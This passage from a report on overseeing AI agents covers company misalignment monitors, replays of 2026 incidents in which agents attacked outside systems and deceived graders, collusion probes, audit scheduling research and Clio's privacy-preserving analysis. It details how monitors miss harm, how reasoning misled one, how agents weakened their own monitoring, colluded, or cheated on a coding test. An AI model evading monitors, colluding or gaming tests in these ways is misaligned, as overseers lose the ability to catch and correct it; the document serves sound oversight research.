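Later stages of review can discard what the monitor correctly flags. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags these transcripts but not how often they reach a person. If the monitor flags 90% of the attacks, the second stage keeps 60% of those and reviewers recognise 80% of what they receive, the whole process catches 43%. When automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms,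 so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

A monitor must also withstand attempts to defeat it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's pipeline in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Agents have also sometimes weakened their own monitoring.

### The monitor for OpenAI's customers

OpenAI runs a separate monitor for customers who use its Astra models. According to its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor checks whether an agent has understood its instructions in situations where the consequences could be serious, such as handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and it can stop the conversation. Because it does not approve actions in advance, a harmful action may already be complete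 by then, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

The monitor's coverage depends on how a customer connects to the model. It reads requests sent through OpenAI's Responses interface, but it can stop a conversation automatically only if the request preserves earlier context in one of three ways. Otherwise, it can only send an alert. It does not cover requests sent through Chat Completions, another widely used interface, although other safety checks still apply there.

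OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users whose chat has been paused to compare the monitor's findings with what they wanted the agent to do. If they are satisfied, they can let the agent continue when that option is available. Developers using the API cannot resume a stopped conversation.

Asking the user makes sense because they know best what the instructions meant. But the user also wants the task finished and may not care about harm to other people. For example, if an agent were about to send a false tip to the police, the police would have no say in whether the agent continued.

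Monitoring also depends on what data OpenAI may keep. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The monitor can still stop a chat, but the user gets no detailed explanation and can't resume it.

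Zero data retention also makes it harder to detect deviation that develops slowly, because existing checks judge each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. In August, the company previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity, unless the customer chooses to share more.

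Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days when customers use its most capable models. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Keeping the data gives investigators more evidence, but customers lose the privacy of zero data retention.

A pooled test for change needs only counts, so the category and severity of OpenAI's alerts would be enough. To find out why a count had risen, OpenAI would still need some customers to share their transcripts.

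### Replaying the incidents of 2026

After the break-ins, both companies tested whether their monitors would have caught them. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That warning would have been useful, but the agents had first got online more than three days before they took data from Hugging Face, so it could have come as much as two days after they got online. In preliminary experiments, Codex's auto-review mode would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

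Anthropic tested several monitors on its first three incidents and found that the new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The table compares auto mode with Anthropic's monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. Anthropic had not built auto mode for this kind of failure. The transcript monitor is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions like these.

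| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result of the monitor that reads transcripts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | 66% | Probably missed, with about 1% of actions flagged |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 55% | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| Research model attacks outside systems | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

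Auto mode may have blocked so little in the third incident because the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. If it had an independent 7% chance of blocking each action, an attack that needed ten actions would finish without a single block about 48% of the time.

The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude Fable 5 for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but this is weak evidence that they can recognise misalignment. They triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive security exercise, so they would presumably have stopped most of the harmless tests too. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of security tests because they flag so much.

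Sampling would have made a poor result worse in the Mythos 5 incident. Suppose the monitor examines a random 0.2% of a model's individual calls, and a run contains 1,000 calls. The monitor has an 86% chance of examining at least one of them. If it flags half of the calls it examines, the chance of at least one flag in the run is 63%. If it flags only 1%, the chance falls to 2%.

Replaying past incidents overstates how well a monitor will perform on the next one. Anthropic built its live monitors in response to incidents like the ones it then tested them on, and OpenAI improved its monitor's recall using lessons from the breach. The samples are also tiny. Catching all three of Anthropic's incidents is little evidence of recall, and so is the fact that its wide search found the four known incidents again. The companies can also replay only the incidents they know about, so the test leaves out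 any deviation that both the monitors and the searches of old logs missed.

A replay also doesn't test how staff would respond to an alert. OpenAI claims only that its system would have paged staff, and the staff who received a real alert on 27 June did not stop the run.

Synthetic attacks would be a better test if people who had not built the monitor wrote them and mixed them into ordinary traffic. GovAI recommends that companies report what share of such attacks reach human reviewers, what share the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. These figures would measure the whole process, including human review, but they are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

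### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Companies read agents' reasoning because it can reveal intentions that their actions don't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since OpenAI found that the agents were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive automated graders.

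In the Mythos 5 incident, however, the model's reasoning misled the monitor. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, also a language model, treated its activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. METR's AI analysts similarly tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

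Removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake. In the research model incident, the monitor raised a flag because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, not because of the tool calls or their results. An operator could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate any flag from either pass. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would nearly double the amount the monitor reads and add the second pass's false alarms. It is also fitted to three known cases, so it has the same weakness as the replays.

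A model might also learn to deliberately write reasoning that looks innocent. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, argues that current models are poor at this. The finding is reassuring about deliberate concealment but much less so about biased reasoning. If biased reasoning leads a model to wrongly conclude that its target is fake, it can mislead a monitor even if the model can't disguise its thoughts.

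Training can make a model's reasoning less honest. If a grader sees the chain of thought and penalizes signs of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the score, but they have not always succeeded. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its training had accidentally rewarded chains of thought. Anthropic found the same problem in a fraction of its own runs and traced it to several configuration errors in its training systems. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software, and it added technical measures to reduce the risk.

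Using a monitor during training can create the same pressure. If a model loses reward whenever the monitor stops a run, it may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop misbehaving. Anthropic says it modified the live classifier in its training environments to avoid encouraging this.

Developers need regular measurements to know whether reasoning is becoming less informative. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) released many of the tests that OpenAI uses for this, along with code for a score called g-mean². The score is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero.

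A monitor can score well and still raise too many false alarms to be practical at scale. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.81, while one with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate scores 0.80. But on a million harmless runs a day, the first would raise 100,000 false alarms and the second 1,000.

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and a scheming model might cover for a copy of itself. OpenAI runs several monitors on each session, including some built on older models. According to Shapiro, OpenAI also plans to test whether a monitor would collude with the agent it is watching.

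## The Arbiter experiment: watching a group of agents on a limited budget

The monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly review one session at a time. In a group of agents, a problem may be noticeable only after a monitor has read several agents' work, and the monitor rarely has the budget to read everything. An arbiter is a monitor that can see which agents exchange work but has to choose whose work to examine.

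### Agents that pass alone and fail together

An agent's answers can change when it learns what other agents think. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this in groups of 50 agents that all ran the same model. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, told it which of two opinions each of the others held, and asked which it supported. The agents kept no memory of earlier steps.

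Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the results. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}, where *m* is the group's current lean, from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to +1 (everyone holds the first), β is the agent's tendency to follow the majority, and *h* is its own bias.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. When the group is evenly split, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time. When 90% of the group supports the second opinion, an agent picks the first only 8% of the time. A group that starts with that 90% majority will stay for a long time at about 94% support for the second opinion, even though its agents would usually reject that opinion in an evenly split group. Testing each agent in an evenly split group would not reveal this.

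With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group in this way, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the new opinion. An arbiter that arrived after the removal would have found 50 ordinary agents agreeing with one another and none of the agents that had caused the change.

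"Misaligned" has a weak meaning in this study. The two opposing positions in that run were gender self-identification and biological sex classification, and the group counted as misaligned if it left the one it would otherwise have settled on. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that such studies define alignment differently and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The effect also appears in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), where groups of agents choosing a common word sometimes agreed on the one they had initially disfavoured.

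### Ten agents and two inspections a round

Suppose ten agents work in rounds, one of them starts to deviate, and the arbiter can inspect two agents per round. The arbiter always recognises a deviating agent when it inspects one.

If the arbiter picks at random, it has a one in five chance of picking the deviating agent each round, so it needs five rounds on average. There is an 11% chance that it still hasn't found the agent after ten rounds.

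The arbiter could instead rank the agents by an easy-to-compute measure of suspicion, such as how many unusual commands each has run, and inspect the top two. If the deviating agent is in the top two in 60% of rounds, the average delay falls to 1.7 rounds. But the arbiter never finds a deviating agent that looks ordinary enough to stay out of the top two.

A compromise is to inspect the top-ranked agent and one of the other nine, chosen at random. The table is based on the assumption that a suspicious-looking agent ranks first in 40% of rounds.

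| Inspections per round | Average delay if the agent looks suspicious | Average delay if it looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 5 rounds | 5 rounds |
| Two by suspicion | 1.7 rounds | Never found |
| One by suspicion, one at random | 2.1 rounds | 9 rounds |

The compromise is faster on average than two random inspections only if more than 58% of deviating agents look suspicious. An operator can't know that share in advance, since it depends on agents nobody has caught.

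Inspecting the agents in turn, in an order reshuffled every five rounds, would find either kind in 3.4 rounds on average and nine at most. But an agent that has just been inspected can tell it is safe from inspection until the next shuffle. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which designs audits for long-lived personal agents, randomises them for this reason and considers predictable audits useless against an agent that games them.

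The same paper also covers which kinds of check to run. If check *k* catches a share *s*ₖ of faults, and misses are independent, a set of checks catches one minus the product of all the (1 − *s*ₖ). The scheduler looks for the set that catches the largest share within the budget. Four different checks that each catch half of all faults would together catch 94%, more than one thorough check that catches 80% and uses as much of the budget as all four. The advantage disappears if the four checks all look for the same signs.

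Faults between agents are much harder to find by random selection. If a deviation is visible only when the arbiter inspects two particular agents together, random selection will pick that pair once in 45 rounds on average. Inspecting a connected stretch of work makes more sense than inspecting separate agents.

### Auditing the work that others depend on

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an arbiter that tracks which outputs each agent used and decides before each round which points to audit. At each point, a language model reads the chosen output and all the work that led to it since the last audited points. If that work looks unsafe, the system blocks it, undoes whatever depended on it, and runs that part again.

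The arbiter chooses which outputs to audit based on exposure rather than on which agents look suspicious. An output's weight is the number of rounds since its author's last audit, multiplied by the number of outputs it can affect, including itself. The arbiter then picks the audit that removes the most unchecked weight downstream.

Suppose five agents pass work down a line and were all audited last round. Their weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Auditing the second agent clears a combined weight of 9 for each of the three agents after it, for a gain of 27. Auditing the first would gain 20 and auditing the third would gain 24, so the arbiter audits the second. If the third agent had gone three rounds without an audit, its weight would be 9 and auditing it would gain 36, so the arbiter would choose it instead. An agent that looks ordinary can't avoid audits indefinitely, because its weight grows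 while it goes unaudited.

The researchers made a fifth of the agents malicious by instructing them to insert false claims, misleading evidence or corrupted results to make the task fail. The groups worked on 150 logic questions, an open-ended task of generating research ideas, and coordination problems for networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Most runs used a Qwen3 model.

On the coordination problems, the attack cut the average score from 0.816 to 0.441, and BRA-Audit restored it to 0.821. PeerGuard, in which agents inspect one another every round, did slightly better at 0.836, as did a method in which agents debate their answers, at 0.866. BRA-Audit used 17% and 28% fewer tokens than these two methods, but still about twice as many as an unguarded group that nobody attacked. Three other methods scored between 0.574 and 0.763.

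Wang and colleagues also varied the audit budget on the other two kinds of work. Without an attack, the groups scored 0.920 on the logic questions and 0.897 on the research task. With an attack and no audits, they scored 0.393 and 0.377.

| Share of candidate outputs audited | Score on logic questions | Score on research task | False alarms on clean runs (logic, research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, by exposure | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0%, 0% |
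| 40%, at random | 0.820 | 0.821 | Not given |
| 40%, by exposure | 0.860 | 0.902 | 4.7%, 6% |
| 100% | 0.893 | 0.897 | 12%, 16% |

Random audits at 40% recovered 81% of the loss on the logic questions and 85% on the research task. Choosing audits by exposure raised these figures to 89% and 100%. On the logic questions, that is an advantage of six questions in 150 over random choice. Most of the benefit therefore came from auditing at all, probably because each audit also covers the unread work leading up to it.

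Auditing everything more than doubled the false alarms and brought no gain on the research task. A false alarm here makes the system redo good work but takes no reviewer's time, so a rate of 5% is tolerable. That rate would be far too high if a person had to review each alarm.

These scores measure how well the group finished its task, not how many malicious agents the arbiter caught or how quickly. The amount of redone work is a rough guide to how late errors were caught. On the logic questions, it fell from 2,840 tokens per question when the arbiter audited 20% of outputs to 940 when it audited all of them, which suggests that more frequent audits caught errors earlier.

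BRA-Audit had its lowest score on electing a leader, at 0.519, compared with 0.593 without an attack. PeerGuard and debate both did better on this problem.

### Letting cheap rules choose

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a method that uses a language model to inspect only suspicious actions. Simple rules first check each action an agent is about to take for risky commands or for sequences such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If an action matches a rule, the language model reads the agent's recent history and can block the action.

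On 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, auditing every action caught 81.5% of the harmful runs, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. The rules cut audits from 8.15 to 2.33 per run, and the system still caught 72.8% of the harmful runs, with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. Before the researchers had the auditor's own model refine the rules and instructions, the system made 6.64 audits per run but caught only 37% of the harmful runs, so the number of audits was evidently not the main constraint.

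The full audit caught ten harmful runs that were missed when rules chose which actions the model inspected. In five of them, the rules failed to flag the action that revealed the harm. Two of these actions were clicks that the log recorded only by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the model examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Choosing better which actions to inspect would therefore have helped with only half of the misses.

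The detection rate also needs correcting because the researchers counted refusals as detections. The auditor's own safety filter refused to process some harmful transcripts, as commercial models did when Hugging Face investigated its breach. Without the refusals, the rate could be as low as 55.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two groups of agents. In one, an outsider tried to extract a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to get a colleague to destroy a data store. The system stopped all ten attacks in each group before the harmful action, raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs of each, and used more than 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. But stopping ten out of ten attacks is consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, and both kinds of attack ended in an obviously dangerous request that someone could write a rule for in advance.

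### Collusion that leaves little in the messages

Some groups of agents do not write down what they are doing, so Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They built committees of four agents and gave some of them a private channel and an instruction to steer the vote in secret. They then used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to score every agent for signs of collusion.

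The probes separated colluding committees from honest ones perfectly on the kind of task they were trained on. On harder, unfamiliar tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method caught only 38% of colluding committees at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports a less favourable result. In earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. They measured the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen refuser, where guessing would give 0.5. For a probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method, the result was 0.46.

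An arbiter that used such a probe to direct its inspections would use much of its budget on agents that had behaved well. Mohsin and Rahman trained a better probe by including refusers, agents that were told to collude but refused, among the honest examples. It caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with a 1% false alarm rate. But when they removed the instruction from what the model saw, the probe's score for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. An alarm that ran during the discussion caught 93% of attempts. It went off in the round when the instruction arrived, again mostly because it detected which agents had received it.

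One probe was trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely whether to join. It does seem to detect the decision to join, catching 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

Reading the public discussion worked even less well. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's target in public before the vote. Even an idealised reader that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5%. After the vote, flagging any committee in which someone voted for the target worked almost perfectly, but by then it was too late to prevent anything.

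Deployed agents may collude without any instruction, as OpenAI's test agents did. Mohsin and Rahman approximated this by training the goal into some agents' weights, and their probes separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly. But the probes may have picked up some other trace of that training. Only an organisation that runs the model itself can use a probe, so a company that rents a model would have to rely on the developer.

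### Larger groups, longer tasks and faults nobody planted

BRA-Audit used about twice as many tokens as an unguarded, unattacked group at all three group sizes, which is mildly encouraging for larger groups. But the largest group tested had only 16 agents, while roughly 1,200 used the main message board during the Hugging Face breach. Auditing 40% of the more than 70,000 messages and files those agents posted would have taken over 28,000 calls to the auditor.

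The map of which agents depend on each other would have been a bigger problem. BRA-Audit needs to know which agents exchange work, but OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated from one another, so its map would have given an arbiter no connections to follow. Long tasks add to the difficulty, because many transcripts from the breach ran to millions of tokens, whereas an unguarded group in the experiment used about 5,000 on each logic question and 23,000 on the research task.

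The planted faults were also easy to detect in that the malicious agents were trying to make the task fail, so their work contained errors an auditor could find. The pricing software at German petrol stations made no such errors, and each step it took looked like competition.

Rose and colleagues tested their detectors on behaviour that nobody had requested. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug stopped them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way the researchers counted as collusion, such as accepting work it could not verify. Only two of those rounds contained any written reasoning about colluding. Three of the five detectors did no better than chance. The agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded, which would explain why they rarely wrote about colluding.

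Directed search has found faults that nobody planted when the arbiter had groups of runs to compare. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same test, and finds the actions that are common in one group but rare in the others. A person reads those actions first. On Commit0, a programming test, this exposed a previously unknown flaw that let agents copy the answers from the project's version history. After the test's maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

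In this and two other cases where the cheating was already known, the reviewer reached the first confirmed example within about four actions on average. Reviewing in random order took between 6 and 91 actions. When shown a similar action from another test, Claude Opus 4.6 called it routine and recognised the problem only after reading a report of it.

The method depends on differences between groups, so it loses most of its advantage when a fault is equally common in all of them. A fault in a single run may also leave no visible pattern. Identical copies of one model share their flaws, so an operator would have to compare them across tasks or with an older version.

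## Clio: finding patterns of use without reading conversations

The reviewers who used Hodoscope could read agents' oddest actions because those actions came from tests. A company that offers a chatbot can't read its customers' conversations in the same way, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and unannounced products, and most would object to staff browsing for anything unusual. In December 2024, Anthropic published a method for finding unexpected patterns across millions of conversations while showing staff only descriptions of large groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares the method to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

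A monitor that reviews individual runs usually checks for something a person has specified, such as a broken security rule. Clio instead groups similar conversations, so staff may find behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

### From conversations to groups

A small language model, originally Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and extracts several features, which Anthropic calls facets. They include the task, the language and a score from 1 to 5 for how worrying the conversation is. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns.

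A second model turns each task summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It places *k* centres, then repeatedly assigns each summary to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members, until the groups stop changing. Requests to "debug a script" and to "find out why my code crashes" should end up in the same group even though they share no important words.

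A larger model then names and describes each group. It reads 50 summaries drawn at random from the group and 50 from just outside it, so that the description captures what sets the group apart. The model also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones. Staff can browse the hierarchy as a map or a tree.

Before staff see anything, Clio drops every group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

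Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so a service with a million conversations a day could examine all of them for about $490 a day. This estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Just reading a transcript of a million tokens would cost 25 cents at the same price, about 500 times as much as an average conversation.

### How well the groups match the conversations

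To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Part of that drop may come from the test data, because the model that wrote the harmful conversations was sometimes evasive.

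Staff also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not belong there. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several subjects, when the summary omitted some of those subjects. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on its Claude.ai chat service span multiple topics, yet each goes into only one group. Clio could therefore group a long conversation by its opening subject and miss a deviation that came later.

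These tests measured how well Clio identifies what people talk about. To find misalignment, an operator has to ask what the model did, and Anthropic warns that the published accuracy figures don't apply to such questions. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, and may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer that nothing was notable.

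The choice of question also determines which deviations are grouped together. The routing error of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, which would be about 8,000 in a random sample of a million. These requests could concern any subject, so if they were spread evenly over 4,000 groups sorted by task, each group would contain only two, and no group's description would mention them. A question about what had gone wrong in each answer might have grouped them together.

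Groups are also a poor basis for measuring change, because two runs of Clio on the same data produce different groups. A group that doubles in size between two months may only have taken in conversations that were previously in a similar group. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories. An operator could apply a cumulative-sum test to the number of conversations in each category and use the open-ended groups to investigate the cause of a rise.

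### Misuse that individual conversations did not reveal

Clio has exposed coordinated misuse by people. In one case, it grouped together a large set of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff investigated, found that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another case, Clio found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. It also flagged heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

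Tamkin and colleagues say that simple text matching would have missed several of these schemes. They don't report how many accounts were involved or how long the schemes had been running, so the cases show that the method can work but not how much it catches.

Misaligned agents could leave a similar pattern. Each note that OpenAI's test agents left for one another looked harmless by itself. If someone had grouped the runs by what the agents did besides the assigned task, the runs with messages to other agents would probably have formed their own group.

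For safety work, Anthropic uses a version of Clio without the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Privacy then depends on restricting who can see the results. When Claude first became able to operate a computer in October 2024, staff used this version to look for risks that testing had not anticipated. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on their group, since some members may have done nothing wrong.

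Clio can also reveal what other monitors miss. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, Anthropic compared Clio's worry score for each group of conversations with the flags from its safety classifiers. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, staff found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But a model also assigns the worry scores, so Clio and the classifiers could both miss the same thing.

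### How companies have used these tools since

In 2025 and 2026, companies used this kind of analysis more for research than for catching faults. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used Clio to match conversations with a standard list of work tasks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) relied on automated classifiers, with no person reading the conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) came closer to detecting misalignment because it looked for conversations in which the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

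In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on a trial in which three outside teams designed their own studies with the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR studied about the same number from Claude Code. The researchers received only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations. When a study found groups of conversations that broke Anthropic's rules, the company passed them to its safety team.

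The trial also exposed a weakness in analysing conversations without reading them. A badly worded question puts conversations into misleading categories, and the researchers can't read a few to check. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that the question was badly worded.

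### What still leaks

Anthropic used a sample of 5,000 conversations to measure how much private information remained after each step. About 10% of the conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group, compared with 1.5% of the first model's summaries. A checking model that had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples detected no such details in the final group descriptions.

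This is a good result, but the test was small. If the groups averaged 100 conversations, as Anthropic's cost estimate assumes, there were only about 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, a clean result from 50 descriptions is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 6%.

The test also did not involve an attacker. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack possible in practice but far too difficult to be worth the reward, and told them it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that filters will be enough without a mathematical guarantee.

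Before Anthropic released the data from its research trial, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

### What a minimum group size hides

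A higher minimum group size protects users better but also hides more faults. If staff can see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 0.1% of a sample of one million conversations stays hidden. These numbers are illustrative, because Anthropic has not published Clio's minimum.

Some related thresholds are public. In a test on 2,000 records, *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) required about 50 per group. A Baselight copy of the data notes for Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work, lists minimums of 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state. The Economic Index minimums apply to places, not to Clio's groups.

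| Minimum group size | Sample | Lowest rate that can appear | Status of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% | Illustrative |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 0.001% | Illustrative |
| 50 | 250,000 | 0.02% | Real sample size from the 2026 trial, illustrative minimum |
| 50 | 2,000 | 2.5% | Published test |

A larger sample reveals rarer behaviour without lowering the minimum, but it takes longer to collect. At a million conversations a day, a fault that affects one in a million takes 50 days to produce 50 cases and nearly three years to produce 1,000. The cases would also have to come from enough different accounts.

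Removing the minimum would not solve the problem, because nothing in k-means ensures that a handful of odd conversations get their own group. Suppose ten of them end up in a group of 1,000. The model that writes the group's description reads only 50 summaries, so there is a 60% chance that it reads none of the ten. Even if it reads one, its instructions are to describe what most of the group has in common.

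Tamkin and colleagues accept this objection. They write that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. They propose using it alongside other methods. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was one of these rare events, and only a monitor that read that run could have caught it.

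Anthropic also keeps the number of groups secret, because people who misuse Claude could use it to work out how much they can do before their conversations form a group of their own. The precaution is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating how common a fault must be before Clio shows it.

### Hiding one conversation with random noise

Clio's privacy rests on models following instructions and on tests that found few failures. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any single record can affect what an operator publishes. Take two collections of conversations, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

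Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ,

and the same holds with *x* and *x*′ swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which can be zero. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing a conversation makes no result more than about 10.5% more likely. Anyone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether a particular conversation was included.

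An operator can keep this promise for a count by adding Laplace noise, a random amount that is usually small, occasionally large, and equally likely to be positive or negative. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. If a model deceived users in five conversations, the published number could easily be −9 or 19. Someone who used that number to guess whether the true count was five or zero would be right about 61% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. The operator would need about 46 cases to tell a real problem from none with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss.

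Repeating the count to reduce the noise would weaken the privacy protection. Averaging 100 noisy counts of the same conversations would shrink the noise to 1.4, but their privacy parameters would add up to 10. At that level, including one conversation could make a result 22,000 times as likely.

The noise matters much less for common behaviour. A daily count that averages 1,000 varies by about 32 from day to day by chance, and the noise raises this to about 35, so a test for change would work almost as well on the noisy counts as on the exact ones. Differential privacy therefore suits an operator checking whether a familiar problem is growing, but not one looking for the first few cases of a new problem.

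### Urania and the price of a guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, applies differential privacy to the whole process of grouping and describing conversations. It adds noise when placing the groups' centres and when counting their members, and drops groups whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the description. That model receives no conversations, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on whether it follows instructions.

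Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chats. The table shows the share of topics in the copy's descriptions that also appeared in Urania's. The middle column is the sum of the privacy parameters for all the steps.

| Urania's setting | Total ε | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
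| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. The first step down reduced the number of groups by only 11% but the topic match by 36%, so Liu and colleagues suspected that the method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation.

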